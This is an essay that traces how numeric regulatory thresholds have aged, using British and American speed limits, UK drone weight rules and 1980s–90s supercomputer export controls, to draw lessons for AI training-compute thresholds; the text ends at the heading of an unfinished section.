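# Numeric Thresholds in Technology Regulation: How They Have Aged and What This Means for AI Compute Limits

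## What a numeric threshold does and how it goes out of date

A numeric threshold is a number in a rule that decides whether the rule applies. Speed limits are a familiar example. Governments have also set thresholds for the weight of a drone, the length of an encryption key, the speed of an exported computer and, since 2023, the computation used to train an AI model. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Such a number stays fixed until lawmakers or officials change it, while the technology keeps changing. The record of these thresholds goes back to the British road speed limits of the 1860s and offers some guide to how the AI thresholds will age.

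### Why lawmakers use numbers

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes a rule as a law under which certain facts lead to a fixed legal result. Under a limit of 65 miles per hour, for example, a driver who goes faster has broken the law regardless of the circumstances. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a judge or jury to weigh the circumstances. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and courts give a standard its content afterwards.

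In 1996, Montana controlled daytime speed with a standard instead of a number. Drivers could go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given conditions such as traffic, brakes, road surface and the view ahead. That March, a patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour on a dry and almost empty highway. Two juries convicted Stanko, but the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). The judges had asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been lawful at that spot. The attorney general could not name one, and agreed that enforcement depended on the individual judgment of about 190 officers. The court struck down the speed clause as too vague, because drivers could not know in advance what was illegal and officers were free to decide case by case.

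One dissenting judge replied that Montanans had lived with the same wording since 1955 and had apparently understood it. That is a fair point about most drivers, but the wording does not tell a driver how fast is too fast. The state set a daytime limit of 75 miles per hour in 1999 and raised it to 80 in 2015, according to STLE's *Reasonable and Prudent*, an article from a society of lubrication engineers. The Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated 2003* (2003) contains numeric limits but also keeps the older duty to slow down when conditions require it.

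Numbers are also easy to check and hard to dispute. British drone rules used to exempt "toy" drones from registration, but the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* found the word ambiguous. The authority recommended replacing it with a weight threshold of 100 grams, which anyone can check with kitchen scales.

The same advantages explain why AI regulators chose training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate this figure before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data. A company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the design or the data. Tests of what a model can do come later and are less conclusive, because experts disagree about which tests are adequate and a developer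 can choose the ones that favor its model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also list ease of measurement as an advantage of governing AI through computing power, but they advise governments to periodically review which computing technologies they control.

The drawback is that the number stands in for something harder to measure. The concern behind a figure like 85 miles per hour is crashes. With AI, the chain is longer. More training compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, which tends to go with greater capability, which tends to go with greater risk. These links are loose, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer study. Other researchers would not use it at all. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus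 on AI policy* (2025) describes a lack of consensus in the field and the trade-off behind it: training compute is easy to measure but may track risk badly, while data on how people use a released model may track risk well but are hard to collect.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Suppose a country road has a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, meant to prevent dangerous driving. A driver doing 60 on a clear, dry, empty morning breaks the law but endangers nobody. The limit is over-inclusive because it prohibits this harmless driving. It is also under-inclusive because it allows someone to drive at 50 on ice, which is dangerous.

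Changing the limit reduces one error but increases the other. A limit of 45 would catch the driver on the ice but also many harmless people, while a limit of 65 would spare the harmless driver but also some reckless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a better measure or a second test, such as the duty of care that Montana combines with a numeric limit. Heim and Koessler describe the same tradeoff for AI. A low threshold burdens companies whose models turn out to be harmless, and a high one lets risky models through. Regulators cannot be sure which error they are making, because nobody knows with much confidence how much risk goes with a given amount of compute.

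Every threshold misclassifies some cases from its first day. It is miscalibrated when it no longer separates the cases the rule is meant to cover from the rest.

### How a threshold ages

Precise rules go out of date faster than vague ones. "Reasonable care" meant something on a road full of horses and still means something now, whereas a speed chosen for horses does not suit cars. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, turn this observation into a small economic model. Leaving out some of its terms, a lawmaker chooses how specific to make a law, *s*, so as to maximise

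N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

Here N is how often the law is applied, V is its value each time it is applied, ω is the rate at which it becomes obsolete, F is the cost of writing it, and C is the cost of deciding a case under it. Extra detail raises V and lowers C, but it also raises F. The model assumes that extra detail is worth less when the law becomes obsolete quickly. Laws that are used often should therefore be specific, and laws for fast-changing fields should be less specific.

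The second result follows almost directly from the assumption, so the model clarifies the argument more than it proves it. Still, a precise number seems poorly suited to a rule for the few developers of the largest AI models, in a field that changes every few months. One solution is to let an agency amend the number without rewriting the law.

The most visible kind of ageing is number drift, in which the measured quantity grows past a fixed number until the rule covers ordinary cases. Training compute thresholds are likely to age this way. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grew about fourfold a year from 2010. The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips had also been doubling about every two years, which brings smaller companies over the threshold. Cheaper training doesn't make a given model more dangerous, but it leaves the regulator with more firms to supervise, and more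 of them are small.

Metric drift occurs when the measured quantity stops tracking what the rule is meant to address. One cause is algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that this progress would soon make any fixed compute threshold outdated, because developers would reach the same capability with less compute. Capability can also start to come from sources the metric does not cover. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, except for one small robotics model, never more than about 14%. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) used pre-training compute as its example of a proxy going wrong. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, had grown in relative importance,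 as had inference compute, the operations a trained model uses to produce its answers. Yet that September, *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing AI regimes and found that all of them used training compute to trigger duties and none used inference compute.

These two kinds of drift can call for opposite changes. The regulator should raise the threshold if ordinary models have grown past it, and lower it if models below it now have dangerous capabilities. Algorithmic progress supports both changes, because it makes models below the threshold more capable and also lets more small developers build models worth worrying about. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a threshold's age whether to raise or lower it.

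Sometimes a threshold goes out of date because officials want the rule to serve a new purpose, not because of a problem with the technology or the metric. Weight is a reasonable guide to how badly a falling drone can hurt someone, but a much worse guide to whether the drone can film people without their consent or carry drugs. Both were concerns in the British review. The Civil Aviation Authority therefore recommended a second condition in addition to weight. From 2028, drones of between 100 and 250 grams should have to broadcast their identity in flight, but only if they carry a camera.

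Finally, a threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design products that fall just below it. Until the end of 2025, people in Britain had to pass an online theory test only to fly drones of 250 grams or more, and the Chinese manufacturer DJI sold several of its Mini drones at 249 grams. When the threshold fell to 100 grams in January 2026, the UK Civil Aviation Authority said the change would extend the requirement to some of the most popular drones. The trade site DroneXL (2025) estimated that the new threshold covered nearly every camera drone on sale, including the whole Mini series.

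Heim and Koessler think this manoeuvre is harder with training compute, because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model if the model's design and training method stay the same. *Beyond Training* cites four techniques, collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, that get around this trade-off: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of earlier models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using unusually large amounts of computation on each answer. A developer might use any of these for ordinary commercial reasons, so deliberate avoidance of a threshold is difficult to prove.

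### FLOP and FLOP/s

Thresholds for computers and AI use two units of arithmetic that are easy to confuse. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a machine can perform each second. The spelling adds to the confusion, since some authors write FLOPS for the rate and others write FLOPs for the total. The total equals the rate multiplied by time.

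Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 1,000 chips about a year, or 53,000 chips about a week. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips seldom sustain their rated speed.

A limit on speed applies to a machine, while a limit on total work applies to an activity, such as a training run. An official can read a machine's speed off a specification sheet before it is sold or shipped, but that figure doesn't show how long the buyer will run it or how many others the buyer owns. Slow machines can exceed a limit on total work if there are enough of them or they run for long enough, so checking compliance requires records of the training run. The two limits also age at different rates, because faster chips erode both, but bigger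 budgets and longer runs also erode the limit on total work.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which would ban both training runs above a certain size and machines above a certain speed. These two, the Miotti and Aguirre proposals, set the same training limit of 10^27 FLOP, but Miotti limits speed to 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre to 10^20. The fastest machine allowed would therefore need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training limit under the Miotti proposal, and 10^7 seconds, just under four months, under the Aguirre proposal.

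### How long a number lasts

For number drift, simple arithmetic gives the time remaining. If a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, the number of years until it reaches the threshold is

t = log(threshold / present value) / log(annual growth factor)

The time t, in years, until a growing quantity reaches a threshold satisfies present value × (growth factor)^t = threshold, so t = log(threshold / present value) / log(growth factor), with logarithms in any base. In an invented example with a threshold of 1,000 units and a present value of 100, growth of 3% a year gives log 10 / log 1.03, or about 78 years. If the value quadruples every year, the time is log 10 / log 4, or about 20 months.

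| Threshold as a multiple of the present value | Growth of 3% a year | Fourfold growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 78 years | 20 months |
| 100 | 156 years | 3 years 4 months |

Each zero added to a threshold delays the date it becomes outdated by the same amount of time, however high the number already is. That delay is a human lifetime in a slow-moving field but less than two years in a fast-moving one. A legislator who sets the threshold very high to gain more time in a fast-moving field ends up with a rule that applies to nothing when it takes effect.

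The formula assumes steady growth, which seldom lasts. It also gives the date when the leading product crosses the threshold, and ordinary products cross later. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a typical product with a tenth of the leader's power crosses 20 months after it. The formula does not account for metric drift, which can undermine a threshold long before any product reaches it.

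### Questions for comparing cases

Comparing thresholds from fields as different as roads and AI chips requires asking the same questions about each one. How did officials choose the number? How long did it take for the number to fail, and did it then cover too much or too little? Who could change it, and how long did the change take?

Britain took 29 months to lower its weight threshold for drones from 250 grams to 100. The 250-gram threshold came from European rules of 2019 that Britain kept after leaving the EU. By 2023 the Civil Aviation Authority thought this threshold was too high, because pilots of lighter drones also needed to know the safety rules. It consulted the public on a threshold of 50 to 100 grams and chose 100, to exclude toys that could do little harm. The authority could only recommend the change, which required secondary legislation. The process ran from the first call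 for comments in August 2023 to the new rule in January 2026, and its two rounds of public comment drew more than 6,000 responses. In 29 months, a quantity that grows by 3% a year rises by about 7%, while one that quadruples every year rises 28-fold.

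## Road speed limits, 1861 to 1995

Parliament set speed limits for powered road vehicles in 1861 and had changed them five times by 1934. It set each limit with a particular kind of vehicle in mind.

### From traction engines to motor cars

The first speed limits applied to steam traction engines, heavy machines that pulled loads and worked on farms. The UK's *Locomotive Act 1861* allowed them 10 miles per hour on the open road and 5 in towns. Many people feared that the engines would frighten horses, block narrow lanes and cause fatal accidents, and in 1865 Parliament cut the limits to 4 and 2 miles per hour. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. An Act of 1878 removed the flag requirement but kept the speed limits and the rule that someone walk ahead.

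These rules made some sense for a machine weighing up to 14 tons, but they also applied to the first cars. In 1895, John Henry Knight built a petrol car that weighed about 250 kilograms and had an engine of about one horsepower. Police stopped it in Farnham, and the local court fined Knight and his assistant for using a locomotive without a licence. A new kind of vehicle had fallen into an old legal category, which differs from number drift because traction engines had not become faster.

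The UK Parliament dealt with the problem by adding weight as a second test. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons from the older rules if they gave off no visible smoke or vapour, and limited them to 14 miles per hour. The Local Government Board, a government department, could lower the limit but not raise it, and set it at 12 miles per hour.

Parliament based the number on the pace of a horse, which members compared with limits of 10 to 14 miles per hour. The law already prohibited "furious driving", but one member explained in 1896 that police judged this largely by how hard the horse was working. A car ran as smoothly at one speed as at another, so police could not have judged a driver this way. This is an exception to the idea that vague rules age better than precise ones, because the ban on furious driving depended on evidence that cars did not provide.

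Parliament raised the limit to 20 mph in the *Motor Car Act 1903* (UK Parliament, 1903). According to Hansard (1906), the record of parliamentary debates, the House of Lords had passed the Bill without a speed limit and the House of Commons added one. Some motorists opposed any limit, while the secretary of their main club offered 25 mph as a compromise. Parliament had little evidence, since the earliest accident statistics date from 1909. Section 1 of the Act also made it an offence to drive dangerously "having regard to all the circumstances of the case". The Act therefore combined a numeric limit with a general standard, as Montana's law did a century later.

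| Year of Act | Limit, in miles per hour | Vehicle it was written for | Years until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10, or 5 in towns | Steam traction engines | 4 |
| 1865 | 4, or 2 in towns | Steam traction engines | 31 |
| 1896 | 14, cut to 12 by regulation | Light vehicles under three tons | 7 |
| 1903 | 20 | Motor cars | 27 |
| 1930 | None | Cars with pneumatic tyres and up to seven passengers | 4 |
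| 1934 | 30 in built-up areas | Motor traffic in towns | Still in force |

### The sunset clause of 1903

The 1903 Act took effect on 1 January 1904 and had a sunset clause, which meant it would expire at the end of 1906 unless lawmakers renewed it. In 1905 the government appointed a Royal Commission, an official inquiry, to advise on what should replace the Act. The commission held 40 sittings and examined 120 witnesses.

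The commission reported in July 1906, five months before the deadline. According to The Spectator (1906), a weekly magazine, it recommended abolishing the general limit of 20 miles per hour. Local authorities would instead set a limit of 12 in towns and villages and at dangerous corners and steep hills, and heavy vehicles without resilient tyres would have to keep to 5. Two commissioners, including the head of London's Metropolitan Police, opposed abolishing the general limit.

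The report came too late in the year for a new Bill, so the government added the 1903 Act to the Expiring Laws Continuance Bill, a routine annual measure that extended a list of temporary Acts. Lord Montagu, a leading advocate for motorists, had suggested this step in March 1906 to avoid another rushed law, and the government had replied that it hoped to bring in a new Bill within twelve months.

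A year later there was still no Bill. Hansard (1907) records Earl Russell's warning to the Lords that a temporary Act could be continued in this way "until it becomes permanent". Lord Allendale replied for the government that it did not intend to renew the Act indefinitely, but would have to renew it again that year. He added that the delay had advantages, because the use of cars was still growing and Parliament would legislate better with more experience. This argument has some merit, but a government can repeat it every year while a technology keeps developing.

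Parliament kept renewing the Motor Car Act until a new law replaced it at the end of 1930, 24 years after it was due to expire. The renewals took little effort. A continuance law of 1912 extended the Acts on its list for a year or so, after which they would expire "unless further continued" (Hansard, 1912). In 1908, a member asked whether the Commons could debate the Motor Car Act's place on the list. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, replied that he understood members could not discuss the merits of the listed Acts (Hansard, 1908).

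Asquith's answer was too strong, because members could propose removing an Act from the list. In a debate reported in Hansard's *Expiring Laws Continuance Bill*, one member tried to remove a tax exemption that Parliament had passed for one year in 1840 and then renewed for 67 years. He withdrew the proposal after a minister promised wider reform. The chairman limited the debate to whether the exemption should stay on the list.

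Striking out the Motor Car Act of 1903 would also have removed vehicle registration and driving licences, which few people wanted to lose. The Irish Free State inherited the Act when it left the United Kingdom, and faced the same problem. In 1924, the Irish government's list of temporary laws to be made permanent included both the 1903 Act and the Locomotives Act of 1865. A member moved to renew the 1903 Act for one year only (Oireachtas, 1924). In 1926, a deputy in the Irish parliament called the law "absolutely obsolete", citing its limit of 20 miles per hour, but said he had not proposed deleting the Act because some control was necessary until a new Bill passed (Oireachtas, 1926). Ireland went on renewing it until 1933.

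The sunset clause produced a serious review on time but did not make Parliament act on it. Renewing the old law required only one line in a schedule, while replacing it required a majority for something new. In 1907 Montagu doubted that the Commons would pass any motoring law without a speed limit, and he expected a new law to bring much heavier penalties. Even some opponents of the limit therefore preferred to keep it.

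### Compliance and enforcement

Drivers ignored the limit long before Parliament removed it. The 1903 Act did not allow a conviction for speeding on one witness's opinion of the speed, as Solicitors Journal explains, so the police began timing cars in speed traps. Russell complained that officers hid beside the most open roads and left the villages unguarded. East Sussex had bought an electric timing device, which he said had earned back its cost many times over. If he was right, the police were enforcing the limit where it mattered least for safety.

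In July 1908 Harold Cox, the MP who questioned Asquith about the Act that month, said that many motorists habitually broke the limit and boasted about it. He proposed fitting every car with a sealed device that would shut off the engine and apply the brake at the legal limit. The minister replied that the Royal Commission had already considered mechanical limiters, and pointed to the engineering difficulties and the expense (Hansard, 1908).

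By the 1920s, official opinion had largely turned against the limit of 20 miles per hour. A government committee recommended abolishing it in 1922, and The Spectator (1922) agreed that it had "no relevance to the facts". In 1927 the Ministry of Transport circulated a draft Bill with two alternative clauses. One removed the limit for ordinary cars. The other kept a limit but would have acquitted drivers who could prove that their speed was safe in the circumstances. The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that 40 miles per hour was under consideration for this limit.

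A second Royal Commission reported in 1929 that not one person in a thousand kept to 20 miles per hour. The Spectator's *Safer Roads* (1929) gave one in a million as a closer figure. Both were probably impressions rather than counts, but apparently nobody argued that drivers were obeying the law. The commission worried that widespread disobedience brought the law into contempt, and it proposed abolishing the limit for cars and motorcycles and punishing dangerous driving much more severely. Accidents had risen from 27,161 in 1909 to 147,582 in 1928, almost exactly in proportion to the number of vehicles.

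Limits for heavy vehicles were easier to change than the limit for cars. Commercial Motor's *Comments upon the Report of the Royal Commission* notes that the Minister of Transport raised the limit for buses and coaches in October 1928. This did not require a new Act, whereas changing the limit for cars did.

### Abolition in 1930 and a new limit in 1934

The UK Parliament's *Road Traffic Act 1930* replaced the single speed limit with a schedule of limits based on a vehicle's weight, use and tyres. Cars with pneumatic tyres and room for up to seven passengers had no limit. Buses with pneumatic tyres could travel at 30 miles per hour, and some goods vehicles were limited to 20 or 16. Locomotives over eleven and a half tons, the heaviest class, were limited to 5 in the country and 3 in towns. These limits were within 1 mile per hour of those set in 1865, so the Victorian limits had remained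 reasonable for the vehicles they were written for.

The 1930 Act also let the minister change existing limits by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approved, but not impose a limit on a vehicle that had none. The next demand was for a new limit, so Parliament had to pass another Act. The 1896 Act had a similar flaw, because it let officials lower the limit for cars but not raise it. The pressure was to raise it, and that also required a new Act.

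Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for the 1930 Act, argued that even 20 miles per hour was dangerous in many circumstances. According to the road history *To the Limit*, accidents fell for two years, and then deaths and injuries climbed steeply. The Road Traffic Act of 1934 introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas.

Lawmakers then had to define built-up areas. A member of Parliament pointed out that the 1929 commission had rejected a limit for these areas because they were so hard to define. The government chose street lighting as the test, and its spokesman admitted that officials had made no special surveys of typical areas (Hansard, 1934). He said that 23% of the country's road mileage lay in the areas of urban authorities, but could not say how much of that mileage was lit. Street lights are easy for drivers to see, but they are only a rough sign that people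 are likely to be walking nearby. According to Commercial Motor, officials could settle marginal cases by declaring that a particular road was or was not built up. The general limit on street-lit roads in England is still 30 mph.

### The American limit of 55 miles per hour

US states set their own speed limits until the oil embargo of 1973. To save fuel, Congress passed a law in January 1974 that withheld federal highway money from any state with a limit above 55 miles per hour. Montana treated a daytime violation as a waste of fuel and fined drivers five dollars.

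Road deaths then fell from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974. People were also driving less because of the fuel shortage, so the limit explains only part of the fall. Congress made the limit permanent in January 1975, and safety gradually replaced saving fuel as the main argument for it.

In *55: A Decade of Experience* (1984), the National Research Council, which advises the US government, estimated that each year the 55 mph limit saved 2,000 to 4,000 lives and added about 1 billion hours to drivers' and passengers' travel time. That is 250,000 to 500,000 hours, or roughly 29 to 57 years, of extra travel for each life saved. A typical crash victim might otherwise have lived about that long, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the limit was worth keeping. The limit had been set to save oil, not to balance time against lives, so its original purpose could not settle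 the question.

Many drivers ignored this limit as well. In 1978 Congress required states to show that a rising share of drivers obeyed it, from 30% in 1979 to 70% in 1983, and later reduced the requirement to 50%. Monitoring on New York's interstate highways in spring 1982 found 83% of drivers above the limit. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and the next year Congress allowed 65 miles per hour on rural interstates. It repealed the national limit in late 1995. Montana then went back to the "reasonable and proper" standard, under which a patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko a few months later.

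### Setting the limit from observed speeds

American traffic engineers have long used a method that avoids such widespread disobedience. They measure the speeds of cars on a stretch of road when traffic is flowing freely and find the 85th percentile, the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed. They then set the limit near that figure, usually rounded to a multiple of five, so an 85th percentile of 66 miles per hour would lead to a limit of 65. On New York's interstates in 1982, the limit of 55 miles per hour was at about the 17th percentile.

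The method assumes that most drivers choose a sensible speed for the road and that the police should concentrate on the fastest few. It is also an early form of indexation, because the limit is tied to how fast people drive. A limit set this way could hardly have stayed at 20 miles per hour through the 1920s.

The objection to the 85th percentile method is that it lets drivers set the rule that is supposed to restrain them. If a higher limit encourages people to drive faster, the next survey will justify a higher limit again. The US National Transportation Safety Board warned of this cycle in 2017 and urged the federal government to give the method less weight. Drivers also choose speeds that feel safe to them but may not be safe for pedestrians. The method reliably produces a limit that people will obey, but the limit reflects the hazard only if drivers judge it well.

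### Why a speed limit can last

Speed limits had two advantages that computing thresholds lack. Vehicle speeds on public roads eventually levelled off, and the limits rose slowly. Britain's limit on the open road was 4 miles per hour in 1865, and its motorway limit has been 70 since 1965. That is a 17.5-fold increase over a century, or an average of 2.9% a year. Training compute that grows fourfold a year increases by the same factor in about 25 months.

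The human body is also about as vulnerable in a crash as it ever was. Brian Tefft, a researcher at the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, estimated in 2011 that a car kills about 10% of the pedestrians it hits at 23 miles per hour and about half of those it hits at 42. Medicine and car design can change these figures only slowly, so a limit of 30 miles per hour in towns can remain reasonable for decades.

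The 1903 limit lasted 27 years although hardly anyone obeyed it, so a limit's survival does not prove that the number is right. People can also disagree about a limit when the hazard has not changed. Wales lowered its usual limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph in 2023 because its government gave more weight to the people hit by cars. Still, both sides in that debate could use crash data collected over many years.

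Unlike the danger of a given driving speed, the danger of a given amount of AI compute grows over time, because algorithmic progress lets developers train more capable models with the same compute. Speed limits would have the same problem if pedestrians became more fragile every year, since the safe limit would keep falling even if cars never got faster.

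## Export limits on fast computers, 1984 to 1995

US officials had to decide which computers were powerful enough to keep from rival countries, but computers kept getting faster. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Until the mid-1980s, an American company needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made that policy unworkable, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them and nobody could track where they all went. In January 1985 the US Department of Commerce began lifting controls on personal computers, starting with models such as IBM's PC-XT.

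Supercomputers were still easy to track, because a few companies made them in small numbers and charged tens of millions of dollars for each. Governments used them to design nuclear weapons and missiles, break codes and hunt submarines. US officials therefore wanted to keep controlling them, and needed a definition of a supercomputer to do so.

### From named machines to a published number

The United States could not control supercomputers alone, because Japanese companies had begun to make them too. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to regulate exports together. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) traces the history of this accord. For its first seven years, the two governments coordinated exports of a list of the ten or so fastest machines. The Commerce Department published no rules and dealt informally with the few American manufacturers. It applied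 the controls to any new computer that exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million FLOP/s.

A list of names suited an industry with about ten relevant products. But manufacturers could not see the terms of the accord, and came to think that officials made arbitrary decisions and that Japan was easier on its own companies. In 1988 Congress required the Commerce Department to publish a definition. That December the department proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops, based on the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer first installed in 1976, rather than on the computing power that any particular weapon required.

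Companies complained that 160 Mflops was too low. In January 1990 the department instead proposed three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 Mflops, which would trigger different security conditions depending mainly on the buyer's country. It also promised to review the numbers every year, but it put off a final definition because the accord with Japan needed changing. The accord did not bind several European companies that seemed ready to enter the market.

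The two governments renegotiated the accord between March and June 1991 and settled on 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a unit from a measure of computer speed that CoCom had adopted a year earlier. The White House announced the agreement in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991), which gave its main purpose as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. The Commerce Department published the new definition and the formula behind it in February 1992.

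| Date | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | About ten named machines, and new ones above 100 Mflops | Unpublished US–Japan accord |
| December 1988 | 160 Mflops | US proposal |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 Mflops | US proposal |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan |
| September 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | US proposal |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan and in force |

The restrictions on exporting a computer above the threshold depended on the buyer's country. Sales between the United States and Japan faced no controls, and sales to close allies such as Britain and France faced few. A buyer in South Korea or Sweden needed a security plan, which could include 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded what the computer did, and limits on who could use it. Officials would generally refuse a sale to Iran. These conditions made sense for a rare machine that cost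 tens of millions of dollars, but they were a heavy burden on a cheaper product with many customers.

### Workstations become supercomputers

Workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and designers, were such a product. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) reported in *High-Performance Computing* that companies sold about 500,000 of them a year worldwide. They warned that the technology was moving so fast that parts of a regulation could be obsolete before officials published it.

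By the mid-1990s, a workstation with one processor could match a single-processor supercomputer of the late 1980s, and manufacturers also began to put several processors in each machine. Export law therefore treated some workstation makers as supercomputer companies. When President Bill Clinton visited one of them, Silicon Graphics, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold because the company's new workstations exceeded it. This is a case of number drift, since a limit meant for the world's fastest machines had come to cover desktop workstations.

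In September 1993 the Clinton administration proposed raising the threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported praise from industry leaders. But the administration needed Japan's agreement, and by December the negotiators had agreed to only 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration brought that threshold into force in February 1994 with a rule, *Computers* (1994), in which officials wrote that they were still seeking 2,000.

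The threshold had risen almost eightfold in 32 months, but some workstations soon passed the new limit too. By 1995 Silicon Graphics had a machine, the PowerOnyx, rated at 2,124 MTOPS.

### The formula for computer speed

CoCom's new measure was composite theoretical performance, or CTP. Earlier measures counted only one type of arithmetic or ignored differences in precision, so officials could not use them to compare every kind of computer. Because CTP depended almost entirely on the hardware, an official could calculate it from the manufacturer's specifications without running any software.

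The calculation starts with a single computing element, usually one arithmetic unit in a processor. In the 1994 rule, its theoretical performance is

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

Here R is how many million operations the element can complete per second, and WL is the word length, or the number of bits in each number it works on. The adjustment L gives more weight to longer numbers, which are more precise. It equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers.

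A hypothetical processor runs at 150 million cycles per second and completes one 64-bit decimal multiplication per cycle. Each multiplication takes 1/150 of a microsecond, so R is 150. L is 1/3 + 64/96, or 1, so the processor scores 150 MTOPS. The rule also requires a separate score for whole-number arithmetic, where R is one third of the number of additions per microsecond. If the processor completes one such addition per cycle, that score is 50 MTOPS. The official uses the higher score, 150.

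If the same processor handled only 32-bit numbers at the same rate, it would score 150 × 2/3, or 100 MTOPS. If it could split its 64-bit circuits in half and complete two 32-bit multiplications per cycle, R would be 300 and the score would be 300 × 2/3, or 200 MTOPS. That is a third higher than its 64-bit score, even though the work is less precise, and it exceeds the 1991 threshold. The Commerce Department replaced CTP in 2006, and the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) cites this kind of inflation as a problem that the new measure would remove.

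For a computer with several processors, the formula adds their scores but discounts all except the fastest, because processors lose time exchanging data. If the processors have separate memories and fast links, the second to the 32nd each count for 75% of their own score. The share falls in steps to 30% for any beyond the 256th. Two of the 150-MTOPS processors would therefore score 262.5 MTOPS. Thirteen would score exactly 1,500, enough to make the machine a supercomputer under the 1994 rule.

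Processors soon far exceeded these thresholds. Intel rates the Pentium G3250, a later desktop processor, at 133,867 MTOPS, or 89 times the 1994 threshold.

### The Stanford study

In early 1995 a government working group chaired by the National Security Council ordered a study of the controls before another round of talks with Japan. The Commerce and Defense departments sponsored it, and Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart carried it out at Stanford University. The House Select Committee (1999), which investigated China's acquisition of American technology, later called their work a key element in the government's decision to relax the controls in 1996.

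Earlier officials had chosen numbers by looking at famous machines and by bargaining with companies and with Japan. *Building on the Basics* proposed a method that others could repeat. It started from three premises on which the controls depended:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers, and weaker machines either cannot solve them or can solve them only badly.
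2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
3. The computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

There is no reason to control exports of fast computers if important problems do not require them, or if no country of concern could use the results. For example, a computer that can design an advanced fighter is of little use to a country whose factories cannot build one. Even justified controls will fail if governments cannot keep track of the computers.

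The researchers thought all three premises had clearly held during the Cold War but held less strongly by 1995. To test the premises, they looked for a range of workable thresholds. The lower bound was the performance of the most powerful computer that governments could not control, and the upper bound was that of the least powerful computer that a remaining military use required. A threshold between the two would be enforceable and keep something important out of reach.

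### The lower bound

To estimate the lower bound, the researchers first looked at computers built in Russia, China and India, which export controls could not restrict. China's Galaxy-II, completed in 1992, reached 400 Mflops. India's Param 8600, from the same year, reached 1,500 Mflops with 64 processors. Engineers in all three countries increasingly relied on Western chips, and by 1995 the best Western workstations were faster than most or all of their machines. The lower bound therefore depended on which Western computers had become too hard to control.

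A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap and easy to upgrade, if many are in use, if dealers sell it and if there is a second-hand market. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The companies also had an interest in what they reported, since a high lower bound would let them export more.

Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand machines in its Challenge series, many of them through dealers. In March 1994 a PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A customer could buy a small machine below the threshold, switch it off, add processor boards and restart it as a supercomputer. The manufacturer might not know how powerful the machine had become, even if it knew where the machine was.

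The researchers judged that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once buyers had installed many units and used ones had come onto the market. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The 1994 threshold was about a third of the lower bound 16 months later. They thought enforcing a limit so far below the lower bound would burden American companies without stopping a determined buyer.

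They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The earlier forecast was fairly safe because, given the two-year lag, the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming onto the market. The later one was more of a guess. It implied growth of at least a third a year, although multiprocessor workstations had become about a hundred times more powerful in the previous three years.

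### The upper bound

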